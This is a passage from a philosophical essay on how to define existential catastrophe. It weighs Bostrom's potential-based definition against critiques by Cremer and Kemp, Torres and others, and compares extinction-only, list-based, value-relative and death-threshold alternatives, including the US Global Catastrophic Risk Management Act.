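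The essay illustrates the moral problem with two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, in a world where 10¹⁴ people might live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill calculated that such a reduction would be as valuable as saving a million lives, so Torres says they would have to flip a coin to choose between the buttons. The calculation assumes that creating a good life is as valuable as saving one, and many people will find this choice a good reason to doubt that.

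Torres also quotes a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation that supports the political objection more directly. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He noted that the two lives count about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards, and he wasn't saying that people in poor countries matter less in themselves. But his reasoning ranks living people by their contribution to a future that most of them had no part in choosing.

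Bostrom wrote in 2013 that one might argue that the direct benefit of saving a billion lives is almost certainly smaller than the indirect effect, good or bad, on existential risk. Torres has reason to be alarmed by this argument, because anyone who accepted it would need to know what the billion people were likely to do before deciding how good it was to save them.

Torres is less careful with some other quotations. The essay quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities "one, two, three, and four", but omits the start of his sentence, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was explaining what follows from utilitarianism, and he has said that there are other moral ends.

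### Ripples, genocide and "dysgenic" pressures

Critics often cite three passages from Bostrom's 2002 paper. In the best known, Bostrom says that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics have been "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He was explaining why existential risks need special treatment. People have learned to cope with other disasters by trial and error, which is impossible if nobody survives the first error. He wasn't dismissing the wars and epidemics, which he called tragic for the people immediately affected.

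His next claim is harder to defend. He says that such disasters have made little difference to how much people have suffered or enjoyed life overall, and haven't settled humanity's long-term fate. But two paragraphs later he names the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that humans created, and the United States developed that bomb during the Second World War, which he counts as one of the ripples. This supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint that nobody understands history well enough to separate existential risks neatly from other catastrophes.

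In 2013, Bostrom made a similar point with a graph of world population, on which the Holocaust and both world wars "scarcely register". The graph shows that population growth can hide terrible events. However, people are interchangeable in it, because a birth anywhere cancels out a murder somewhere else.

The second passage gives genocide as an example of a "local terminal risk" and mentions that several Native American nations were annihilated. On Bostrom's grid, "local" refers only to how many people a risk affects, though the word sounds dismissive. "Terminal" is the worst level of severity, so he considers genocide as bad for its victims as an existential catastrophe would be for humanity.

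In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) still object to leaving genocide out. They argue that its perpetrators try to remove a way of being human from the world for good, which sounds much like a permanent loss of potential. Bostrom could reply that the loss must also be drastic for humanity as a whole. But that depends on whether humanity has one potential or each people has its own. A totalist will say that other people can live equally good lives, so most of the potential remains. Someone who thinks a people's language and traditions are irreplaceable will say that the loss is complete and that nothing elsewhere can make up for it.

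Schuster and Woods go too far when they say that we could verify an existential event only once everyone was dead. People would survive some existential events, such as a permanent tyranny or collapse, and in the same chapter they criticise Bostrom for counting it as a failure if we merely remain human.

In the third passage, Bostrom lists "dysgenic" pressures among the possible causes of a crunch, a permanent failure to become posthuman. He suggests that an advanced society may need a certain proportion of intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seem to have fewer children. Over a very long time, he says, humans might evolve to be less intelligent and more fertile. He gives three reasons not to worry: IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, genetic engineering might soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence or good health, and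 evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant.

A reader who saw only the heading would therefore be misled. But "dysgenic" comes from the eugenics movement, whose supporters used claims like these to justify sterilising people by force, and Schuster and Woods include it among the terms that Bostrom uses without reflection. The example is also strange, because a species somewhat less clever than ours that loved having large families could be perfectly happy. It appears on a list of existential disasters only because it might never become posthuman.

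### Whose world ends?

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world people mean when they say the end of the world is approaching. Their subtitle contrasts "white apocalyptic visions" with the futurisms of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour.

The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, whom Schuster and Woods quote, says that Indigenous peoples have already endured many of the things others dread most about climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. On this view, some worlds have already ended, and their survivors know things about living through catastrophe that theorists of existential risk have mostly ignored. Schuster and Woods illustrate this neglect with a literature search. Bostrom had complained in 2013 that a database contained 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer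 than 50 on "human extinction". They searched it again in March 2020 and found only 100 on "human extinction" but 7,166 on "genocide".

The question is easy to answer for a virus that kills everybody, because everybody's world ends, but much harder for the collapse of industrial civilisation. Billions of people would probably die in a collapse, and almost everyone would want to prevent that. But someone whose ancestors lost their land to industrial states might not agree that humanity's potential lies in rebuilding those states.

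Critics disagree about what to do instead. *Apocalypse from Below* reports that many political theorists consider apocalyptic politics dangerous, though some have recently defended it. It lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among those who fear that such politics encourages authoritarian and discriminatory responses to climate change. Chipato and Chandler question whether decolonial, Indigenous and Black visions of the future escape the problem, because attempts to move beyond modernity can bring back its habits of discipline and its faith in progress. Their warning seems sensible, because if existential risk researchers adopted a different group's vision of the future, people who didn't share it could make the same complaint.

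### Taking the beliefs away

People can use a concept without sharing the beliefs of the person who introduced it. The statistician Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, but the correlation coefficient he developed gives the same answer whoever calculates it. Defining "potential", however, requires a judgement about what is valuable. The table shows whether each of Bostrom's four classes would still be a catastrophe if each of the three beliefs were removed in turn, and if all three were removed together. This helps show how much of the category relies on his own judgement.

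| Class | Without transhumanism | Without total utilitarianism | Without strong longtermism | Without all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes, for other reasons | Yes, for the people it kills | Yes, for the people it kills |
| Permanent stagnation | Yes, because far fewer people would live | A collapse is. A happy plateau is only if posthuman lives would be much better | Mainly if people now alive suffer or miss out | A collapse or a tyranny is, but a happy plateau isn't |
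| Flawed realisation | Yes, though a wholly posthuman future might now seem flawed too | A tyranny is, but having too few happy minds isn't | Mainly if it happens soon | A tyranny is |
| Subsequent ruination | Yes | Yes, if it destroys something valuable | Too distant to matter much now | Too distant to matter much now |

Removing transhumanism alone changes little. It eliminates the 2002 category of "crunches" but not the 2013 category of "stagnation". A total utilitarian with no interest in enhancement could still want ordinary humans to settle space, because far more of them could live there, and would then count a billion contented years on Earth as a failure. To avoid that conclusion, one must also give up total utilitarianism or give less weight to the distant future.

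If we reject strong longtermism, subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects but later permanently loses them, becomes almost irrelevant. Bostrom already says that we needn't worry about it in practice, because all we can do about it now is try to reach technological maturity in good condition.

Cremer and Kemp are right about the happy plateau, but their criticism doesn't undermine the whole category, because extinction passes every test, and so do collapse and tyranny, at least if they would happen soon. They are also right that without total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, there is much less reason to put a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction ahead of saving a million people.

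### The politics of emergency

Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach also distorts decisions about which risks to tackle and how. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten, and from climate change at one in a thousand. Cremer and Kemp would ask instead how much warming adds to the overall chance of extinction. They think it is naive to ask whether climate change *is* an existential risk, because disasters interact. A hotter world might be more prone to war, for instance, and less able to recover from a pandemic.

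They also noticed that existential risk researchers were often willing to stop dangerous experiments in biology but not the development of advanced AI. They suspected that this was because AI, unlike those experiments, is central to the techno-utopian future. That may have been fair in 2021, but it doesn't fit everyone now. In the 2025 symposium, Greg Colbourn thought extinction very likely unless the world enforced a moratorium on superintelligence.

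According to Cremer and Kemp, the approach leaves humanity in a trap. We can either develop technologies so dangerous that we need constant surveillance to survive them, or stop and suffer the existential catastrophe of stagnation. Ord thinks that giving up further technological progress would ensure our eventual destruction by natural disasters. Cremer and Kemp answer that natural risks are small, by their best guess no more than about 0.05 per cent a century, and that we could learn to deal with asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every other technology. At 0.05 per cent a century, humanity would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving for 100,000 years but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a million. Both sides could therefore be right, and how much Ord's point matters depends on how far ahead we look.

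Cremer and Kemp most fear what governments might do in the name of preventing extinction. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to threats by taking emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it helped support mass surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

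They think Bostrom's work could encourage this reflex. In an article on the vulnerable world hypothesis, he considers what would happen if some invention allowed almost anyone to devastate civilisation. One solution he discusses is for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could intervene in time. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that some people read this as hypothetical speculation, but point out that he published the article in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk. Torres, who has a similar worry, told Farsight, a magazine about the future, that if people see artificial general intelligence as a threat to civilisation, almost any sacrifice will seem justified to prevent it.

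These dangers are real, but most of them come from the fear of catastrophe in general. The American government didn't need total utilitarianism to give the president control of nuclear weapons, and "extinction" would be as useful to an aspiring dictator as "lost potential". Bostrom's broad definition also gives people a reason to resist such a dictator, because it counts a permanent surveillance state as a catastrophe and an extinction-only definition doesn't. But a calculation with 10⁵² lives can seem to justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. Cremer and Kemp are surely right that a representative group of citizens would be very unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for such a reduction.

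### What would most people choose?

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to help decide which risks are worth taking. They suggest surveys, assemblies of people from around the world to discuss the futures they prefer, and a field with a wider range of backgrounds and values. They would also send policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies for approval. Kemp, Xu and colleagues make a similar proposal for climate change in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, repeating their earlier recommendation that assessments of catastrophic climate risk should feed into open, deliberative democratic methods.

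Cremer and Kemp argue, among other things, that democracies make better decisions. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of more able but similar people. This is a good reason to involve many kinds of people in estimating risks. It is a weaker reason to let them decide what humanity's potential is, because everyone in Hong and Page's model judges solutions by the same standard, and people who disagree about enhancing the human body don't share one.

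Cremer and Kemp's argument from safety is better. Voters have an interest in avoiding disasters that might kill them, and Cremer and Kemp note that citizens often seem more cautious than their governments. The public shows little support for using nuclear weapons, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching policies to cut emissions.

Bostrom also appeals to democracy. He finds it plausible that most of the world's people would, after reasonable deliberation, support policies to reduce existential risk, even if future people had no say. This is close to predicting what Cremer and Kemp's assemblies would decide, so holding such assemblies could in principle settle part of the dispute.

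The existing evidence partly supports Bostrom on extinction. Coleman and colleagues found that most Americans in one survey called preventing extinction the highest priority for governments, but that another group ranked it low on a list of issues. Neither result shows whether people would consider it a catastrophe if humanity stayed happy but stopped advancing, and Cremer and Kemp say far more research is needed into what the world's population wants from the distant future.

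An assembly's conclusions might also depend on who writes the briefing. In Schubert and colleagues' experiment, describing a long and utopian future more than tripled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The organisers would have to decide whether to mention such a future and how likely to say it is. They could ask people with different views, such as a totalist, a conservationist and a priest, to write separate briefings, but they would still have to choose the writers.

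One way to avoid these disputes might be to leave the good undefined, as Ord does, and protect as many options as possible. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't identify threats to our potential until we know what it is, although they accept that an asteroid would remove many options that people might plausibly want. People who disagree about what is good can still agree to prevent an asteroid strike, but they may not agree on whether enhancement or the settlement of space would improve humanity's future or ruin it.

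### Voters who don't exist yet

Democratic decisions about the distant future would leave out most of the people they affect. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be more than a million future people for each person alive today. Cremer and Kemp say it is very risky to give a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of our species, but everyone alive today is also a tiny minority if future people are counted.

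The critics could fairly reply that eight billion people are still far more representative than a few dozen philosophers. Future people can't attend an assembly, and anyone who claims to speak for them will probably rely on their own idea of what those people would want. Longtermists already claim to speak for them, which is part of what the critics object to.

Majority voting could also fail the peoples Schuster and Woods want to protect. In a vote of everyone alive, an Indigenous nation of 10,000 people would have one of every 800,000 votes. A majority could democratically approve a project that destroyed the nation's land. Such a nation needs rights that a majority can't remove, and perhaps a veto over decisions about its territory. Similar limits could protect future people, for example by requiring a very large majority for anything that later generations couldn't reverse.

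This wouldn't help if doing nothing were also irreversible, or if the decision changed what later people wanted. An assembly could ban altering human biology or allow it, and the people who grew up with either result would probably be glad of it.

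## Would another definition be more neutral?

If people could define existential catastrophe without referring to humanity's potential, they wouldn't need to vote on what that potential is. The simplest way is to count only extinction, which is how American law already uses the term.

### Counting only extinction

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". "Potential" here means only that the outcome might happen. The definition is in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), alongside a definition of global catastrophic risk, which covers events serious enough to significantly damage civilisation worldwide or set it back.

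The same part of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress every ten years, with expert estimates of both kinds of risk over the following 30 years. Congress chose a sensible definition for that purpose, because two experts who disagree about space settlement can still estimate the chance that everyone will die, and later readers can compare their estimates.

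Congress left out the word "premature". This does no harm over 30 years, because extinction that soon would be early by almost any standard. Over longer periods the word matters, because humanity can't last forever. If "premature" means earlier than physics requires, then dying out after a trillion good years would be premature if a trillion and one were possible. Bostrom's standard of technological maturity avoids this problem but reintroduces a disputed view of progress. A fixed cutoff, such as a thousand years from now, is probably the best choice for research. It is arbitrary, and a plan that postponed extinction from year 999 to year 1,001 would appear to eliminate the risk, but people can apply the cutoff without sharing a moral theory.

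The meaning of "human" is less clear than it looks. The assessment that Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out under the Act at the research organisation RAND includes a section on differing interpretations of human extinction. If conscious, intelligent successors replaced us, humans would be extinct on a literal reading of the Act, but humanity would have survived under the extinction-only definition that Greaves prefers, which covers any intelligent, sentient life from Earth.

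Any definition that covers only extinction leaves out some enormous losses. One of Greaves's examples is climate change so extreme that it permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making humanity die out any sooner. If that number fell from ten billion to a hundred million, only 1 in 100 of the people who could otherwise have been alive at any later time would be.

Under the Act, such a disaster would still count as a global catastrophic risk, so officials would have a reason to study it. But that category also includes disasters from which the world would recover within a few decades. The Act has no separate term for permanent collapse or tyranny.

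Some people may think this is right, because the word "existential" ought to concern whether something exists. Greaves partly sympathizes, but replies that this is a reason to rename the broader concept rather than abandon it. She also points out that people who don't think extinction would be very bad may still need the broader concept, because they can regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe on that scale.

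### A list of feared outcomes

A definition could keep the clarity of "extinction" and add a few other outcomes by name. Sundaram and Mani (2025) partly do this in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster risk office and the International Science Council. They find no settled definition and adopt a working one that covers extinction and "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". A longer list might add a permanent world dictatorship.

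Greaves calls replacing evaluative terms with descriptive ones in this way "going descriptive". Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, and she considers two possible reasons.

One reason to want a more neutral definition is that scientists sometimes work in settings that discourage openly evaluative language. Greaves thinks the natural solution is to keep the concept evaluative and use it to choose what to study. Researchers could then investigate how an AI system might keep a regime in power without deciding whether this would be an existential catastrophe. That seems right, since a doctor can study what makes a disease fatal without defining "tragedy".

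The other possible reason is that people disagree about values. Greaves replies that changing the definition only moves the disagreement. Suppose a totalist and a follower of Benatar are discussing a world in which everyone happily stops having children. Under a descriptive definition, they agree that this is an existential catastrophe, but the follower of Benatar considers it good. Under an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible, but the follower of Benatar denies that this is one.

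The better definition may depend on its purpose. Forecasters need to be predicting the same event, and governments that sign a treaty need to know what they have promised to prevent, so both have reason to prefer a descriptive definition. In public argument, an evaluative definition makes people seem to agree more than they do. A campaigner could truthfully say that nearly everyone opposes the loss of humanity's potential, even if they disagree about whether to ban enhancing the human body.

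Drafting the list is difficult because people disagree about what counts as recovery. Sundaram and Mani quote a definition from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on large-scale risks. The definition includes disasters that kill much of the population and leave the survivors unable to rebuild "to current standards of living". Suppose a plague killed half of humanity, and the survivors built a peaceful world that never became richer than Italy was in 1960. The plague would meet this definition, although some people would regard the recovery as complete.

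"Dictatorship" raises a similar problem. If it means any world government that nobody can remove, it includes a kind and competent one. Adding "oppressive" would exclude that case but reintroduce a value judgement. Torres objects that the word "permanent" excludes a civilisation that lies in ruins for a billion years and then recovers. Replacing it with "lasting at least ten thousand years" would solve that problem, but the cutoff would be arbitrary.

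Greaves says that definitions generally trade informativeness against simplicity and breadth. A list tells people what to look for, but it can include only what someone has already thought of. Someone writing a list in 1900 would be very unlikely to include humanity's replacement by machines without consciousness, but a definition based on lost value would have covered that case.

### Saying whose values

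Another solution is to keep the evaluative definition and name the values it relies on. People would then call an event an existential catastrophe only *according to view V*, where V might be totalism, a person-affecting view or the considered beliefs of a particular community.

Making Greaves's definition relative to an evaluator's values would be a smaller change than it seems. She already accepts that whether something counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the evaluator, because people have different evidence. Her formula uses the evaluator's probability function, and it could also use their value function, V. Torres's proposal to protect any future population "that we care about", or would care about if we knew of it, also depends on someone's values, but a definition that mentions V requires the speaker to say whose.

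Suppose three researchers agree that over the next century there is a 3 per cent chance of extinction, a separate 2 per cent chance of a miserable dictatorship that nobody can remove, and a separate 10 per cent chance that humanity settles permanently into a happy plateau. The first, a totalist who had expected humanity to fill the galaxy, would put existential risk at 15 per cent. The second, who thinks the plateau would be splendid, would say 5 per cent, and the third, using the American legal definition, would say 3 per cent. If they published only those totals, readers would think they disagreed about the facts.

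The drawback is greatest in law and public argument. A legislature can't direct officials to prevent whatever is catastrophic according to V without first choosing V, which restarts the dispute about neutrality. A speaker who warns of "an existential catastrophe according to totalism" will also alarm far fewer people than one who warns only of "an existential catastrophe". That hurts the speaker but perhaps not the audience, who learn which belief the warning depends on.

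Some moral views can't supply a V. A contractualist who compares individual complaints one at a time may have no number for the value of a whole future. And if V can be anything, a man who cares only about his church can call its closure an existential catastrophe according to his view. He would be using the definition correctly, but people could no longer tell from the term what sort of event he meant.

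### Five cases

The table compares an extinction-only definition, Bostrom's 2013 definition, and an expected-value definition under two views. In the two replacement cases and in voluntary extinction, everyone now alive lives a full, contented life first. Under the dictatorship, life is grim for nearly everyone.

| Case | Extinction only | Bostrom 2013 | Expected value, totalism | Expected value, person-affecting view |
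| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A contented Earth without mature technology | No | Yes | Yes, if a much larger future was likely enough | No, unless living people miss out on much longer lives |
| Replacement by happy successors | Disputed | No, if they use mature technology well | No | No |
| Replacement by unconscious machines | Disputed | Yes | Yes, unless they create many happy beings | No |
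| A locked-in dictatorship | No | Yes | Usually | Depends how grim it is and how soon it comes |
| Painless voluntary extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if future lives would be good | No |

Under Bostrom's definition, the contented Earth counts as an existential catastrophe because humanity never reaches technological maturity. For a totalist, it counts if some event closed off a far more populous future that had a reasonable chance of happening. On the person-affecting view, the only people who could lose out are those alive today who would otherwise have lived much longer.

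The disputes about replacement in the extinction-only column come from how "human" is defined. Replacement by happy successors counts as extinction if "human" means *Homo sapiens*, but not if it means any intelligent, sentient life from Earth. Replacement by unconscious machines counts as extinction under both definitions, but not if intelligent life is enough, as in Bostrom's definition of humanity. He still considers it a catastrophe because he thinks the machines' future would have little value. A totalist can agree, but would change her mind if the machines filled space with happy beings of some other kind.

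Bostrom's definition counts the dictatorship as stagnation if the regime blocks technological progress, and as a flawed realisation if it reaches technological maturity but wastes it. Totalists will usually agree that the dictatorship is a catastrophe, but not always. Suppose humanity would otherwise have stayed on Earth and had 10¹⁶ more lives, each worth 100 units of welfare, and the dictator instead settles the galaxy with 10³⁰ people whose lives are worth 1 unit each. Total welfare rises from 10¹⁸ to 10³⁰, so totalism implies that the takeover is an enormous improvement. Most people would see this as an objection to totalism.

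On the person-affecting view, the answer depends on what the regime does to people who are already alive. If they have 40 good years left on average, immediate painless extinction would deprive them of those years. A regime that made every year worth only 30 per cent as much would deprive them of the equivalent of 28 years, or 70 per cent of that loss. That meets a threshold of 50 per cent but not one of 90 per cent. If the regime took over after they had all died, they would lose nothing. A tyranny that began today and fell in 150 years would be as bad for them as one that never fell, so permanence, which is central to Bostrom's category, would hardly matter.

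For Bostrom, voluntary extinction is an existential catastrophe even if it is benign, because he includes every premature extinction. For a totalist, it is one only if the lives that never happen would have been good on balance. On the person-affecting view it isn't a loss, and neither is replacement by happy successors or by unconscious machines, as long as the change doesn't distress people alive now. Many people who find this view attractive will be uncomfortable with a definition that treats a flourishing civilisation, a world of unfeeling machines and an empty planet alike. But the view does better if the happy successors replace us by killing everyone. That is a catastrophe on the person-affecting view, while totalism might still count it as a gain.

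Bostrom's column is much closer to the totalist one than to the others, as Cremer and Kemp would expect. The two differ because he counts a benign extinction whatever the future would have been like. All four columns can match only in the case of happy successors, and only if the end of *Homo sapiens* doesn't count as extinction.

### Different words for different disasters

The remaining option is to give up on a single definition that suits everybody. Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of existential and global catastrophic risk from what they call *extinction ethics*, the study of what is good or bad about human extinction, and *existential ethics*, the study of what is good or bad about different forms of society. A climate scientist could then estimate the chance of a global famine without taking a position on posthuman life.

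This is a good division of labour, but it can't entirely remove values from the study of risk. Researchers have to choose what to study, and they tend to choose losses they think matter. Someone who thinks a happy plateau would be harmless is unlikely to fund research into its causes, while a totalist might consider that research urgent.

Researchers who prefer the term "global catastrophic risk" often define it by the number of deaths. Sundaram and Mani report several thresholds. Bostrom and Ćirković mentioned ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and in 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation suggested the death of a tenth of the world's population. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as the food supply. They chose the higher figure to identify unprecedented disasters, since the Black Death may have killed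 more than a tenth of humanity. Covid-19 falls far below both fractions, and the 1918 influenza, which killed about 5.4 per cent of the world's population on the highest estimate, also falls below them.

Nearly everyone thinks mass death is bad, so people with different values can easily accept these thresholds. But both of Parfit's wars meet them, and the definition doesn't treat the war that nobody survives any differently. A dictatorship that killed few people wouldn't count. Sundaram and Mani's own working definition also includes events that alter humanity's future trajectory, which could cover the dictatorship, but someone would then have to decide which changes of trajectory are bad.

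Torres finds another problem with sorting disasters by size. The version of Bostrom's grid in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) puts the number of people affected and the number of generations affected on a single axis, even though the two can vary independently. Ageing kills everyone, but humanity survives because new people are born, while a runaway greenhouse effect could kill everyone and leave no successors. An inherited mutation may begin with one person and affect descendants for centuries. Torres therefore measures spatial and temporal scope separately, and describes an existential risk as global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in severity. This makes the grid more precise but doesn't settle which futures are bad enough to count as terminal.

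*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies disasters by which critical system they would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. For example, people might be unable to deflect a large asteroid, and dust from the impact could spread through the atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin the food supply. A nuclear war might block sunlight too, so a food reserve could help in both cases. People can use this scheme to find ways to prevent disasters or limit the harm, whatever they think about the distant future.

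The scheme works less well for lock-in. A permanent dictatorship might keep farms, hospitals and power stations running because its rulers would need them. A newer United Nations category, "hazards with escalation potential", may be easier to apply to political dangers. The features of these hazards include an ability to bypass established responses and to erode trust and cooperation, according to *What could go wrong?*, an online article about such classifications. But many hazards with these features would never become permanent, so the category can't replace Bostrom's, though it can help identify what might escalate.

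People could also say "extinction", "unrecovered collapse" or "lock-in" when that is what they mean. A dispute about volcanoes shows how this could help. Sundaram and Mani report that Ord put the risk from supervolcanoes this century at about 1 in 10,000, while Mani and a colleague put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6. They suggest that Ord may have greatly underestimated the danger. But his figure is for an existential catastrophe, and civilisation could survive an eruption that threatened it, so much of the gap may come from comparing different events.

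Using separate terms would cause few problems in law, because governments mostly deal with one hazard at a time. Sundaram and Mani note that the Biological Weapons Convention covers even an attack far too small to be a global catastrophe. Separate terms would cause more problems for public campaigns, because one phrase is easier to remember than several, and "existential catastrophe" reminds people that disasters with very different causes can all be irreversible.

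Even with separate terms for extinction and permanent dictatorship, a government with a limited budget would have to compare them. Suppose it could reduce either the risk of extinction by one percentage point or the risk of permanent dictatorship by two. If the two outcomes were equally bad, it should reduce the risk of dictatorship. If life under the dictatorship would be worth more than half as much as life in freedom, and the two futures were otherwise alike, it should reduce the risk of extinction. With separate terms, officials would have to make that judgement openly, whereas under maxipok they would treat the outcomes as equally bad without having to say why.
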